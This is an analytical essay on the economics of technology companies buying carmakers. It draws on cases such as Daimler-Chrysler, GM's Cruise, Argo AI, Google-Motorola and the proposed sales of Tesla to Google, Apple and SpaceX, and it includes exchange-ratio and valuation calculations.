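Dealers are expensive to remove. General Motors (GM) spent about $2 billion buying out Buick dealers in a programme it finished in 2025. By the end of 2023, nearly 1,000 dealers had accepted and GM had recorded about $1 billion of the cost, or roughly $1 million per dealer. At that price, buying out every GM dealer in North America would cost $4.6 billion. The real cost would be much higher, because a typical Chevrolet dealer sells far more cars than a Buick dealer and might refuse to leave.

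Selling a whole brand doesn't end the seller's obligations. When PSA bought Opel and Vauxhall in 2017, General Motors paid PSA about €3 billion to take over some of the pensions, more than PSA paid for the car business. General Motors kept other Opel pensions. It also promised to cover certain claims over older cars, and owners in four European countries are still suing over those cars' emissions.

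Changing production plans can cost a carmaker billions of dollars. General Motors recorded $7.9 billion of charges in 2025 after deciding to make fewer electric cars than planned. About $3.2 billion was for equipment and other assets that had lost value. Most of the rest was to compensate suppliers and cancel contracts. A technology company that cut back petrol cars to make room for robotaxis would face the same kinds of claims.

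A buyer that kept only a few plants and sold or closed the rest of the company would have paid a control premium for factories it could have bought separately for much less. Rivian and Lucid have fewer obligations than General Motors because they sell directly to customers, have no large captive lender, and are too young to have many retirees. But they also lack the profitable business that pays for General Motors' obligations.

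### Vehicle programmes and software releases

A new owner would also have to get its engineers to work with the carmaker's. General Motors says a new vehicle takes two years or more to develop, and many programmes take three to five. Partway through, the carmaker freezes the design. Suppliers then make the tools that stamp the panels and mould the plastic parts, and engineers test complete cars for crash safety and durability. The carmaker usually produces the model for several years to recover what it spent.

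Driving software can change faster than the cars it runs on. Engineers can test a new version in simulation, try it on a few cars, and then send it to the rest of the fleet. If it causes problems, they can often restore the previous version the same day. The sensors and computers change more slowly than the software, but still faster than most cars. Waymo is on its sixth generation of hardware in about 17 years.

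Suppose engineers find that moving a lidar by five centimetres would remove a blind spot. Before the design is frozen, they only need to change a drawing. Afterwards, the carmaker may need a new tool for the roof panel, different wiring and another round of tests, and its suppliers will charge for the changes. The vehicle engineers will want to wait for the next version of the car. That will seem absurdly slow to the software engineers, who may release dozens of improvements in the meantime.

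The carmaker has good reason to be cautious, because mistakes in hardware are hard to undo. General Motors recalled the electric Chevrolet Bolt in 2021 because defects in its battery cells could cause fires. GM set aside $2.7 billion for the recall, though its battery supplier, LG, agreed to reimburse much of the cost. Developers of a driving system must also be careful about safety, but they can correct most software errors without bringing the car to a workshop.

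The usual solution is to agree on an interface that specifies where the sensors attach, how much power they get, and which commands the brakes and steering accept. Each group can then work at its own speed as long as it keeps to the interface. But two separate companies can agree on such an interface by contract, without a purchase. Even if the interface has to keep changing, a technology company that owns the carmaker can order a change but can't make the new tools arrive much sooner.

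Tesla shows that one company can combine the working methods of carmakers and software companies. It often changes parts during production instead of waiting for a new model. But Tesla developed these habits when it was young. Volkswagen, an established carmaker, tried to introduce them by creating a software division, Cariad, in 2020. Late software delayed important Porsche and Audi models, and Cariad lost more than €2 billion a year from 2022 to 2024. Volkswagen then turned to Rivian for help, becoming one of its largest shareholders. Cariad's troubles suggest that an established carmaker can't simply adopt software companies' methods, even when its management wants it to.

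### Daimler and Chrysler

The car industry's best-known failed merger was between two established carmakers. Daimler-Benz, the German maker of Mercedes, bought Chrysler in 1998 for about $36 billion in shares. The companies called it a merger of equals and promised large savings from buying parts together and sharing technology. Chrysler had been one of the world's most profitable carmakers, but by late 2000 it was losing money heavily.

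In 2007 Daimler sold 80.1% of Chrysler to the investment firm Cerberus. Cerberus committed $7.4 billion, but most of it went into Chrysler, and Daimler ended up paying about $650 million to complete the sale. Chrysler went bankrupt two years later.

This was partly because the companies integrated poorly. Mercedes managers worried that sharing parts with Chrysler would hurt their brand's prestige, so the companies shared much less than promised. Several of Chrysler's top American executives left within two years. In 2000 Jürgen Schrempp, who ran the combined company, told the *Financial Times* that he had always meant Chrysler to become a division, which angered people who had believed in a merger of equals. Sharing technology could work well, as it did with the Chrysler 300, a successful saloon that used Mercedes parts, but that car didn't go on sale until 2004.

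Chrysler would probably have struggled even without the merger. It had high costs and ageing models, and it depended on minivans and SUVs just as competitors were bringing out better ones. Fuel prices then rose, and the financial crisis followed. General Motors, which had no German owner, went bankrupt about a month after Chrysler. The merger shows that integration can go badly, but it is unclear how much of Chrysler's decline the merger caused.

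Geely, by contrast, left Volvo's headquarters in Sweden and gave its managers considerable freedom after buying the company in 2010. Volvo's sales more than doubled between 2009 and 2023. A technology company could do the same and would probably do less damage than Daimler did. But the carmaker's managers would then decide how many robotaxis to build and which models to drop. The buyer would have paid a control premium for the right to make those decisions, and the more of them it left to the managers, the less it would get for that money.

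### General Motors and Cruise

General Motors, a carmaker, tried the reverse combination in 2016 by buying Cruise, a San Francisco self-driving start-up. WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* puts the price at $581 million, while ABC News' article of the same title gives at least $1 billion. The higher figure probably includes payments to employees who stayed.

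Cruise went on to lose more than $10 billion. General Motors appears to have invested more than the $2.4 billion that WBHM reports, since in 2022 alone it paid $2.1 billion for SoftBank's Cruise shares and put another $1.35 billion into Cruise. Honda, Microsoft and other investors also helped cover the losses.

Being owned by a carmaker solved Cruise's supply problem. General Motors (GM) built self-driving versions of the Bolt for Cruise and planned to make the Origin, Cruise's purpose-built vehicle, at the Detroit plant GM had kept open after the strike. In 2021 Cruise aimed for $50 billion of annual revenue by the end of the decade. In 2023 it had only about 400 robotaxis on the road, far fewer than GM could have supplied.

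In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, because its driving system had misjudged what had happened. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise then halted its services and recalled its vehicles (CleanTechnica, 2024). Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (2024).

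Cruise's owner, General Motors, might have prevented the attempt to hide that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian if it had supervised the company more closely. It had let Cruise keep its own management and culture, and lawyers who investigated the crash for Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Closer supervision couldn't have corrected the driving system's mistake, however.

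The two companies had also disagreed about strategy. Dan Ammann, a former president of General Motors who ran Cruise, left suddenly in December 2021. He reportedly wanted to take Cruise public and focus on robotaxis, while Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, wanted to use Cruise's technology in private cars as well. This disagreement, almost two years before the crash, is the clearest integration problem in Cruise's history.

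In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Its executives had insisted for more than a year that they were still committed to Cruise (Mathews, 2024). In *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024), the company cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and estimated that the change would save more than $1 billion a year. Barra told analysts, "A robotaxi business is not GM's core business," according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). General Motors recorded about $1.7 billion in charges for pausing the robotaxi service in 2023, shelving the Origin and finally ending the service.

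The crash set Cruise back by at least a year, but Cruise ended because its owner, General Motors, ran out of patience. Alphabet has been far more patient with Waymo. But if Alphabet owned General Motors, carmaking would be outside its core business, as Cruise was for General Motors, and would compete with Alphabet's data centres for money.

### Ford, Volkswagen and Argo AI

Two carmakers funded Argo AI, a self-driving developer in Pittsburgh. Ford committed $1 billion in 2017. Volkswagen joined in 2020 with $1 billion in cash and a self-driving unit valued at $1.6 billion, and each carmaker then owned 39% of Argo, according to Quartz. Argo tested its driving system on Ford cars and on Volkswagen's electric van, the ID. Buzz. It planned to use the van for a shared taxi service in Hamburg by 2025.

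When Ford first invested in Argo AI, it expected to have driverless cars on the market by 2021, Smart Cities Dive reports. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022. Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*, report that Ford thought it would have to spend billions more and wait over five years for a return. Ford preferred to spend the money on driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. Ford's CEO, Jim Farley, said "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves". He still expected driverless cars to matter to Ford's business, according to Wessling (2022), in *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI’s shutdown*.

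Ford's $2.7 billion write-off mostly reversed a paper gain of about $3.5 billion, which it had recorded in 2020 when Volkswagen's investment raised Argo's value. Volkswagen wrote off about €1.9 billion.

Argo had no crash like Cruise's, and it had begun driving without anyone at the wheel in Miami and Austin a few months before it closed. But its technical work was taking much longer than its owners had expected. Ford's pessimism was reasonable, since even the Alphabet division that includes Waymo is still losing money four years later.

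The delay forced Argo to close because it depended on its owners, Ford and Volkswagen, for funding. Naughton and Raymunt report that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to leave too, and Argo couldn't find other investors. By then, both chief executives who had agreed the partnership, Jim Hackett at Ford and Herbert Diess at Volkswagen, had been replaced. Volkswagen lost less than Argo because it could change developers, keeping its plans for Hamburg and continuing with Mobileye's driving system.

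In both cases, the owner had plenty of cars and gave up on the driving system. Neither case directly tests what happens when a technology company buys a carmaker, but they show that a lack of cars wasn't what held these developers back, and that a parent company may abandon a business it considers secondary even after spending billions on it.

### Google and Motorola

Google has already bought a manufacturer while supplying software to that manufacturer's competitors. In 2012 it paid $12.5 billion for Motorola Mobility, which made phones that ran Google's Android software. Less than two years later it agreed to sell the phone business to the Chinese company Lenovo for $2.91 billion.

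Google lost less than the full difference. SiliconANGLE (2014) puts the purchase price at $6.9 billion after subtracting the cash and tax benefits that came with Motorola. Google had also sold Motorola's set-top box business to Arris for $2.35 billion, according to Next TV's *Google Unloads Motorola Mobility*.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase price | $12.5 billion |
| Cash that Motorola held | −$3.2 billion |
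| Tax benefits | −$2.4 billion |
| Sale of the television-box business | −$2.35 billion |
| Sale of the phone business | −$2.91 billion |
| Cost before running losses | $1.6 billion |
| Losses while Google owned Motorola | Nearly $2 billion |
| Cost of what Google kept | About $3.6 billion |

The real cost was probably somewhat higher, because Lenovo paid only $660 million in cash at first. The rest was $750 million in Lenovo shares and $1.5 billion that it could pay three years later, according to Stratechery's *Google’s Tasty Lemonade*.

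Google kept most of Motorola's patents for about $3.6 billion. Helft (2014), in *Lenovo aims at smartphone market, agrees to buy Google’s Motorola unit*, describes them as the main reason for the purchase, because Google and its partners were facing many lawsuits over Android. Their value is hard to know. Google valued Motorola's patents and technology at $5.5 billion in its accounts. But in 2013 a judge set Microsoft's payment for some of the patents at about $1.8 million a year, when Motorola had wanted as much as $4 billion a year. The patents may still have discouraged other lawsuits.

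Google's purchase of Motorola failed as a way into manufacturing. Google cut Motorola's workforce from 20,000 to 3,800 and still lost money. A buyer of General Motors couldn't make cuts on that scale without a long fight with the union. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, argued in *Lenovo to acquire Motorola Mobility* that a company needs to be fully committed to making phones to do well in such a competitive market. Doing well in the car market would take at least as much commitment.

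### Would other carmakers still cooperate?

Buying Motorola also put Google in competition with the companies that used Android. Google promised to treat Motorola like any other phone maker, but Samsung and the others had reason to worry that Motorola would get new software first. Next TV notes that selling Motorola to Lenovo removed that conflict. A company that bought a carmaker would have the same problem if it wanted to supply its driving system to other carmakers.

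But the other phone makers stayed with Android. Android's share of smartphone sales rose from about half in late 2011 to nearly 80% in late 2013, while Google owned Motorola. Stratechery argues that owning Motorola gave Google valuable leverage with Samsung, which dominated Android sales and might otherwise have moved away from Android. Google and Samsung signed a broad patent agreement just before the sale of Motorola to Lenovo.

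The phone makers had few alternatives, though. Apple didn't license its software, and Microsoft's Windows Phone had few apps. Carmakers have several driving systems to choose from, so they could switch more easily. Motorola was also a fairly small phone maker by 2012, while General Motors sells more vehicles in the United States than any other company.

How much a developer could lose depends on how successful it would have been as a neutral supplier. Let a be the share of other carmakers' new cars that would use its driving system if it stayed neutral, and s the share of the market that the acquired carmaker has. Suppose that carmaker would also have used the system in a fraction a of its cars, but puts it in all of them after the purchase. The developer sells fewer systems overall if the fraction of its outside business that leaves is more than

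s(1 − a) / (a(1 − s))

General Motors had 17.2% of the American market in 2025, which gives these results:

| Share of cars using the system if the developer stays neutral | Outside business it could lose before sales fall |
|---|---|
| 10% | All of it |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 80% | 5% |

A developer with few customers could gain by buying a carmaker to get its system onto the road. A very successful supplier would lose sales if the purchase drove away even a small part of its business. Nvidia therefore has much more to lose than Waymo, which doesn't yet sell its driving system for private cars. The calculation leaves out the carmaker's price and generously assumes that every General Motors customer would want a self-driving car.

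Cruise and Argo offer some evidence that carmakers will work with a developer owned by a competitor. Honda invested in General Motors' Cruise and planned to use the Origin in Tokyo, and Volkswagen joined Ford as an investor in Argo. But both wanted shares in the developer as well as its technology. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, Honda had to drop its Tokyo plans. Given that experience, a carmaker might ask a competitor's developer for a stake or a guaranteed right to keep using the software.

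Carmakers often sell parts and vehicles to competitors, so Toyota and Hyundai might keep supplying Waymo even if Alphabet bought General Motors. They would be more reluctant to share their future models with Waymo in joint development. Toyota and Waymo said in 2025 that they would explore using Waymo's technology in private cars, and that project would probably be harmed first.

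## The proposals to sell Tesla to Google, Apple and SpaceX

No technology company has bought a carmaker that mass-produces cars, but three have had some chance of buying Tesla. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, informally agreed to sell the company to Google in 2013 and later asked Apple's chief executive to discuss buying it. In autumn 2026 he backed a merger with SpaceX, which he also runs. The board committees reviewing that merger abandoned the effort on December 7.

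### The handshake with Google

The account of the Google deal comes from Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk, which relies on two people with direct knowledge of it. In early 2013 thousands of people had paid deposits on the Model S, Tesla's new saloon, but too few were completing the purchase. Early cars had faults, and word had spread. Tesla was running out of cash. In the first week of March, Musk proposed to his friend Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, that Google buy Tesla.

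Google would pay about $6 billion for Tesla and spend another $5 billion expanding Tesla's factories. The stock market valued Tesla at about $4 billion at the time, so the premium was roughly 50%. Google could easily afford the deal, since it had about $50 billion in cash and securities, and it had paid more for Motorola the year before.

Musk also wanted guarantees that Google would not break up or close Tesla before Tesla had produced an affordable electric car, and that he would run the company for eight years or until that car was in production. Page accepted the outline, and the lawyers started on the details.

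Meanwhile, Musk had told about 500 employees to drop their usual work and sell cars to people who had paid deposits. Tesla delivered about 4,900 cars that quarter and in May reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million. Its share price more than doubled between the end of March and the end of May. At the higher price, Tesla raised about $1 billion from investors and repaid a $465 million government loan nine years early. Musk no longer needed a buyer, and the talks ended. By the end of September, Tesla was worth more than $20 billion.

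Neither company has published any terms, and Page told Vance only that he wouldn't speculate about rumours and that making cars was far from what Google knew. The claim of a handshake deal therefore relies on two unnamed people, though their account is consistent with Tesla's financial results.

Tesla's proposed sale to Google is the closest any company has come to buying a carmaker to expand a self-driving business. Google had a driving system, which Tesla lacked, but no car of its own. The two companies were also discussing self-driving technology that spring, as Musk said publicly in May, though he thought Google's sensors were too expensive. But the offer came from Tesla, which needed money. Google's self-driving project had only a few dozen test cars and could buy those from any dealer.

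The guarantees would also have taken away much of the control Google was paying for. Grossman and Hart argued that ownership matters because the owner makes the decisions a contract leaves open. Under this contract, Musk would have made the largest decisions. If Google had wanted Tesla to postpone its affordable car and build a robotaxi, it would have had to persuade him. Google's $5 billion might well have run out before that car, the Model 3, reached customers in July 2017, since Tesla spent more than $7 billion on plants and equipment from 2013 to 2017.

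### Apple's refusal to meet

In December 2020, after a news report about Apple's plans for a car, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had once tried to interest Apple in buying Tesla. He said that this was during "the darkest days of the Model 3 program" and that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, refused to meet him. Musk put the price at a tenth of Tesla's value in December 2020, or about $60 billion. In July 2021 he said that Tesla had been worth about 6% of its value that month, or roughly $41 billion. Tesla's market value in 2017 and 2018 was mostly between those two figures.

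In April 2021, Cook told the journalist Kara Swisher on a *New York Times* podcast that he had never spoken to Musk and that he admired the company Musk had built. This is consistent with Cook having refused a meeting, but he didn't say whether he had received a request or why he might have turned it down.

Tim Higgins wrote in his 2021 book *Power Play* that Musk and Cook discussed a sale by phone, that Musk asked to become chief executive of Apple, and that Cook swore and hung up. Musk denied this and said that he and Cook had never spoken or written to each other. Apple referred reporters to Cook's podcast interview. Both men deny ever speaking, so the call probably didn't happen as Higgins described it.

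Lower-level contacts seem to have gone further. Musk confirmed in February 2014 that he had talked with Apple, but wouldn't say whether they had discussed an acquisition. A 2024 Bloomberg investigation of Apple's failed car project reported that Adrian Perica, who ran Apple's acquisitions, had met Musk to discuss buying Tesla when it was worth less than $30 billion. Cook reportedly ended those talks early.

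Cook's lack of interest in buying Tesla suggests that a low price is not enough to make a rich technology company buy a carmaker. Apple had about $285 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2017, a driving system in development and no factory. Tesla lost almost $2 billion that year, and Musk later said that it had come within about a month of bankruptcy. The most likely reason Cook was not interested is that Apple had cut its project back to driving software in 2016. He told Bloomberg in June 2017 that Apple was concentrating on autonomous systems. Tesla was then struggling to build one model in volume, and Apple would have had to take on that problem before it had a working driving system to put in the car.

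### SpaceX and the two committees

SpaceX was considering a merger with either Tesla or xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, as early as January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Said to Consider Merger With Tesla or xAI* (2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February. Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Tesla, which had invested in xAI, got clearance in March to convert that investment into a small stake in SpaceX. SpaceX went public in June.

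On October 20 Musk told SpaceX's investors that combining the company with Tesla was a good idea and that both boards had set up special committees to consider it. He also said that a merger wasn't certain (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*). A special committee is a group of directors who have no direct financial interest in a deal, negotiate it and can turn it down.

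SpaceX's committee was to evaluate a combination, while Tesla's was to explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Tesla's directors could therefore have chosen a contract or a joint venture instead of a combination.

Tesla's committee was its chair, Robyn Denholm, and two other directors, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung. Two venture capitalists, Roelof Botha and Randy Glein, led the talks for SpaceX, according to The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026). SpaceX's committee hired Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, and Tesla's hired Evercore. All five directors had long-standing ties to Musk, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉与SpaceX合并新进展，五名谈判董事曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

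They hoped to finish by the end of the year, but Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2026), dated December 7, announced that the talks had ended because the committees couldn't agree on Tesla's and SpaceX's valuations or other terms. Tesla dissolved its committee and dismissed the advisers. In its filing, SpaceX attributed the failure to "price and other terms", according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026).

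The merger talks between Tesla and SpaceX reportedly centred on a premium of 10% to 30% over Tesla's share price. Tesla was worth $1.48 trillion on October 20, which implies a price of $1.63 trillion to $1.92 trillion, according to *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after price disagreements* (Deutscher, 2026). *Tesla and SpaceX merger talks end over valuation, Tesla falls 9%* (Dina, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* estimate that the combined company would have been worth about $3.6 trillion.

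### How an exchange ratio divides the value

SpaceX was expected to pay in shares. In such a deal, the two sides negotiate an exchange ratio, which is the number of new buyer shares that the target's shareholders receive for each share they own. If the buyer's shares trade at $100 and the target's at $50, a ratio of 0.5 matches the target's market price and a ratio of 0.6 gives its shareholders a 20% premium.

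The ratio also decides how much of the combined company each group owns. If the buyer is worth S, the target is worth T and the premium is p, the target's shareholders end up with this fraction of the company:

(1 + p)T / (S + (1 + p)T)

Just before the talks ended, SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion and Tesla $1.62 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). The table uses the sum of those values, $3.41 trillion, for the combined company, which assumes that the merger itself creates no value.

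| Premium | Tesla shareholders' part of the company | Value moved to them from SpaceX shareholders | Their gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | None | None |
| 10% | 49.9% | $81 billion | 5.0% |
| 20% | 52.1% | $155 billion | 9.6% |
| 30% | 54.1% | $223 billion | 13.8% |

Tesla's shareholders would gain about half the advertised premium, because they would own about half of the combined company paying it. If the premium were above about 10.5%, they would own more of that company than SpaceX's shareholders would, even though SpaceX would nominally be the buyer.

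Share prices moved against a deal from the day Musk confirmed the talks. Tesla's rose by nearly 14% and SpaceX's fell by about 6%, according to *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX would then have had to issue about 21% more shares to match Tesla's market price. Tesla's total market value rose by only about 9% between October 20 and early December, which would bring the figure down to 16%. Either increase would have used up much of a generous premium over Tesla's October price before a deal was signed.

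The price implied by the reported range of premiums therefore depended on the starting date. A 10% premium on Tesla's October 20 value came to $1.63 trillion, almost exactly what Tesla was already worth in December. Applied to the December value, the same range gave a price of $1.78 trillion to $2.11 trillion. Tesla's directors could hardly recommend an offer at the market price, while SpaceX's directors had reason not to pay a premium on a share price that their own talks had pushed up.

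Outside analysts disagreed about the price too. On the morning the talks ended, the investment bank Jefferies raised its target for Tesla's shares to $435, assuming a 15% premium, Dina reported. Dan Ives, an analyst who had expected a deal this year, thought Tesla's shareholders needed more than $475 a share.

Tesla's shares fell by more than 11% that day, to slightly below their value on October 20, so most of the rise since then seems to have come from expectations of the merger. SpaceX's shares fell by about 2%. If investors had thought the merger would only move value from SpaceX's shareholders to Tesla's, SpaceX should have gained roughly what Tesla lost, about $180 billion. They apparently expected the combined company to be worth more than the two separately, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

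### Why a shared chief executive complicates it

Musk owns about 45% of SpaceX's shares and about a fifth of Tesla's. For every $100 billion that a higher price moved from SpaceX's shareholders to Tesla's, he would gain $20 billion on his Tesla shares and lose $45 billion on his SpaceX shares. A 20% premium would have cost him about $39 billion. He therefore had a financial interest in a low price for Tesla, although as its chief executive he was responsible for getting its shareholders a good price.

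Musk also knows both companies' plans, and each board depends on him to carry them out. If he had taken part in the negotiations, ordinary shareholders would have had trouble telling whether the terms came from real bargaining, so the boards kept him out.

Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar panel installer that Musk chaired, showed the risk of making such a deal without a special committee. Tesla paid about $2.6 billion in shares, and shareholders sued. The other directors settled for $60 million, and Musk won in 2022 only after a trial in which the judge found the price fair but criticised his involvement in the process.

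Tesla's shareholders also had to approve the SpaceX merger, by a majority of all shares, not just those voted. Assuming Musk could vote his 20%, he would have needed 37.5% of the remaining shares. If only 70% of the remaining shares were voted, he would have needed about 54% of those votes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Musk called this "quite a high hurdle".

The committees turned down a deal that Musk had publicly recommended and that many investors had priced in. This suggests that the committees were more independent than their members' ties to him implied.

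### What the merger was for

The reasons Musk gave on the October call, "super-intelligent software, chip design, the Terafab", had little to do with cars. The Terafab is a chip plant that Tesla and SpaceX are building in Texas with Intel to make and package processors and memory on one site. Deutscher reported that its chips would go into Tesla's vehicles and SpaceX's planned satellites for running AI models in orbit.

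The companies are already building the plant without a merger, which makes the plant a weaker reason to merge. But every contract between two companies that Musk runs raises the same suspicion as the merger did, so each board has to check that the other company isn't getting the better terms. A single owner wouldn't need these checks. Coase would have recognised them as a cost of using the market, though a strange one, since it arises only because the two companies share a chief executive.

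Control is a more convincing motive for a merger with SpaceX. Musk has about 84% of the votes at SpaceX and 20% at Tesla, where each share carries one vote. He could have about 74% of the votes in a combined company if SpaceX's supervoting shares kept their extra votes, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. He would own only about a third of its shares. Jed Dorsheimer, an analyst at William Blair, thought the merger's main purpose was probably to raise Musk's voting control of Tesla. In a hostile account, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, Dow (2026) points out that Musk has complained for years about having too little control of Tesla.

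SpaceX's shareholders also had a financial reason to favour a merger. It could have made SpaceX eligible for the S&P 500 share index, and funds that track the index would then have had to buy roughly 10% of SpaceX's freely traded shares, according to a JPMorgan estimate in Free Press Journal's *Tesla-SpaceX Merger By Year End?*.

None of these motives involves a shortage of vehicles. Tesla (2026) built 451,758 vehicles in the second quarter. At that rate, it could build all the vehicles Waymo needs for 2027 in less than three days, but SpaceX has no fleet to put them in.

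### Regulators in Washington and Beijing

After a merger agreement, the deal would still have faced antitrust reviews around the world and scrutiny from national-security agencies in the United States and China, according to Dina. SpaceX launches satellites for the Pentagon, while Tesla makes about half its cars in Shanghai. American officials could worry that China might use the Shanghai factory to put pressure on a defence contractor. Chinese officials worried that cars covered in cameras would come from a supplier to the American armed forces. China has restricted Teslas near some military sites since 2021.

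In July Tesla's executives were told to prepare to spin off, sell or even close the Chinese business, according to DealStreetAsia's *Tesla weighs sale of China business*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Musk called the report "absurdly fake news" and said nobody had ever discussed the idea, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk rejects report claiming Tesla is planning China business split*. But in November Bloomberg reported that the companies still had to decide what to do about China, according to 凤凰网. If they did consider giving up the Shanghai factory, that is further evidence that SpaceX didn't want Tesla for its cars.

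William Blair suggested that the companies gave up because they expected regulators to refuse approval. Jon McNeill, a former Tesla executive, pointed to concerns about corporate governance. Both are possible, since Tesla cited valuation "among other things" in its filing. Regulatory risk can also lead to a dispute about price, because the two sides have to decide who pays if a government blocks the deal. But the filings mention price and not regulators, and share prices alone had made agreement difficult.

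Tesla and SpaceX could revive the merger. Matthew Schaller, an investment manager, told International Business Times that a fall in Tesla's shares or a rise in SpaceX's would change the case for a merger (*Tesla and SpaceX Call Off Merger Talks*, 2026). Tesla's shares started to fall the same day.

### What a buyer of Tesla would have been paying for

The SpaceX talks are weak evidence about whether a self-driving company would buy a carmaker. Tesla develops its own driving system and makes its own robotaxis, so SpaceX would have acquired a complete self-driving business, while Waymo or Uber would be buying only one part of one. The talks are better evidence of how hard it is to agree on a price and satisfy two governments.

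General Motors' shares are worth about $19,000 for each vehicle it sells in a year. At that rate Tesla, which is building about 1.8 million cars a year, would be worth around $35 billion, or 2% of its market value in early December. Investors attribute the rest to robotaxis, robots and other businesses that they expect to grow. The table gives the same measure for all three proposals. Nobody named a price for the Apple proposal, so the table uses Musk's two later estimates.

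| | Google, 2013 | Apple, around 2018 | SpaceX, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price or value | $6 billion | $41–61 billion | $1.63–1.92 trillion |
| Tesla's cars a year | 22,500 | 245,000 | 1.8 million |
| Price per yearly car | $270,000 | $170,000–250,000 | $0.9–1.1 million |
| Buyer's driving system | In testing | In testing | None |
| Tesla's finances | Nearly out of cash | Nearly out of cash | Profitable |
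| Why it failed | Tesla recovered | Cook wouldn't meet Musk | Price and other terms |

Tesla was never a cheap source of cars, even when close to bankruptcy. Google would have paid more than 200 times as much per car as PSA later paid for Opel. It would have bought a promising electric car and the people who designed it, but very little production.

A sale to Google was possible because Musk would sell Tesla only if it would otherwise run out of money. Tesla was also in financial trouble when a sale to Apple was proposed, but Apple wasn't interested. By 2026 Tesla had enough money to refuse an offer, and its shareholders expected a premium on a share price that already reflected investors' hopes for great success with robotaxis.

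A distressed carmaker may also recover or fail before a large company can complete a purchase. Google and Tesla had a price and were both willing, but Tesla stopped needing the deal during the few weeks their lawyers spent on the details.
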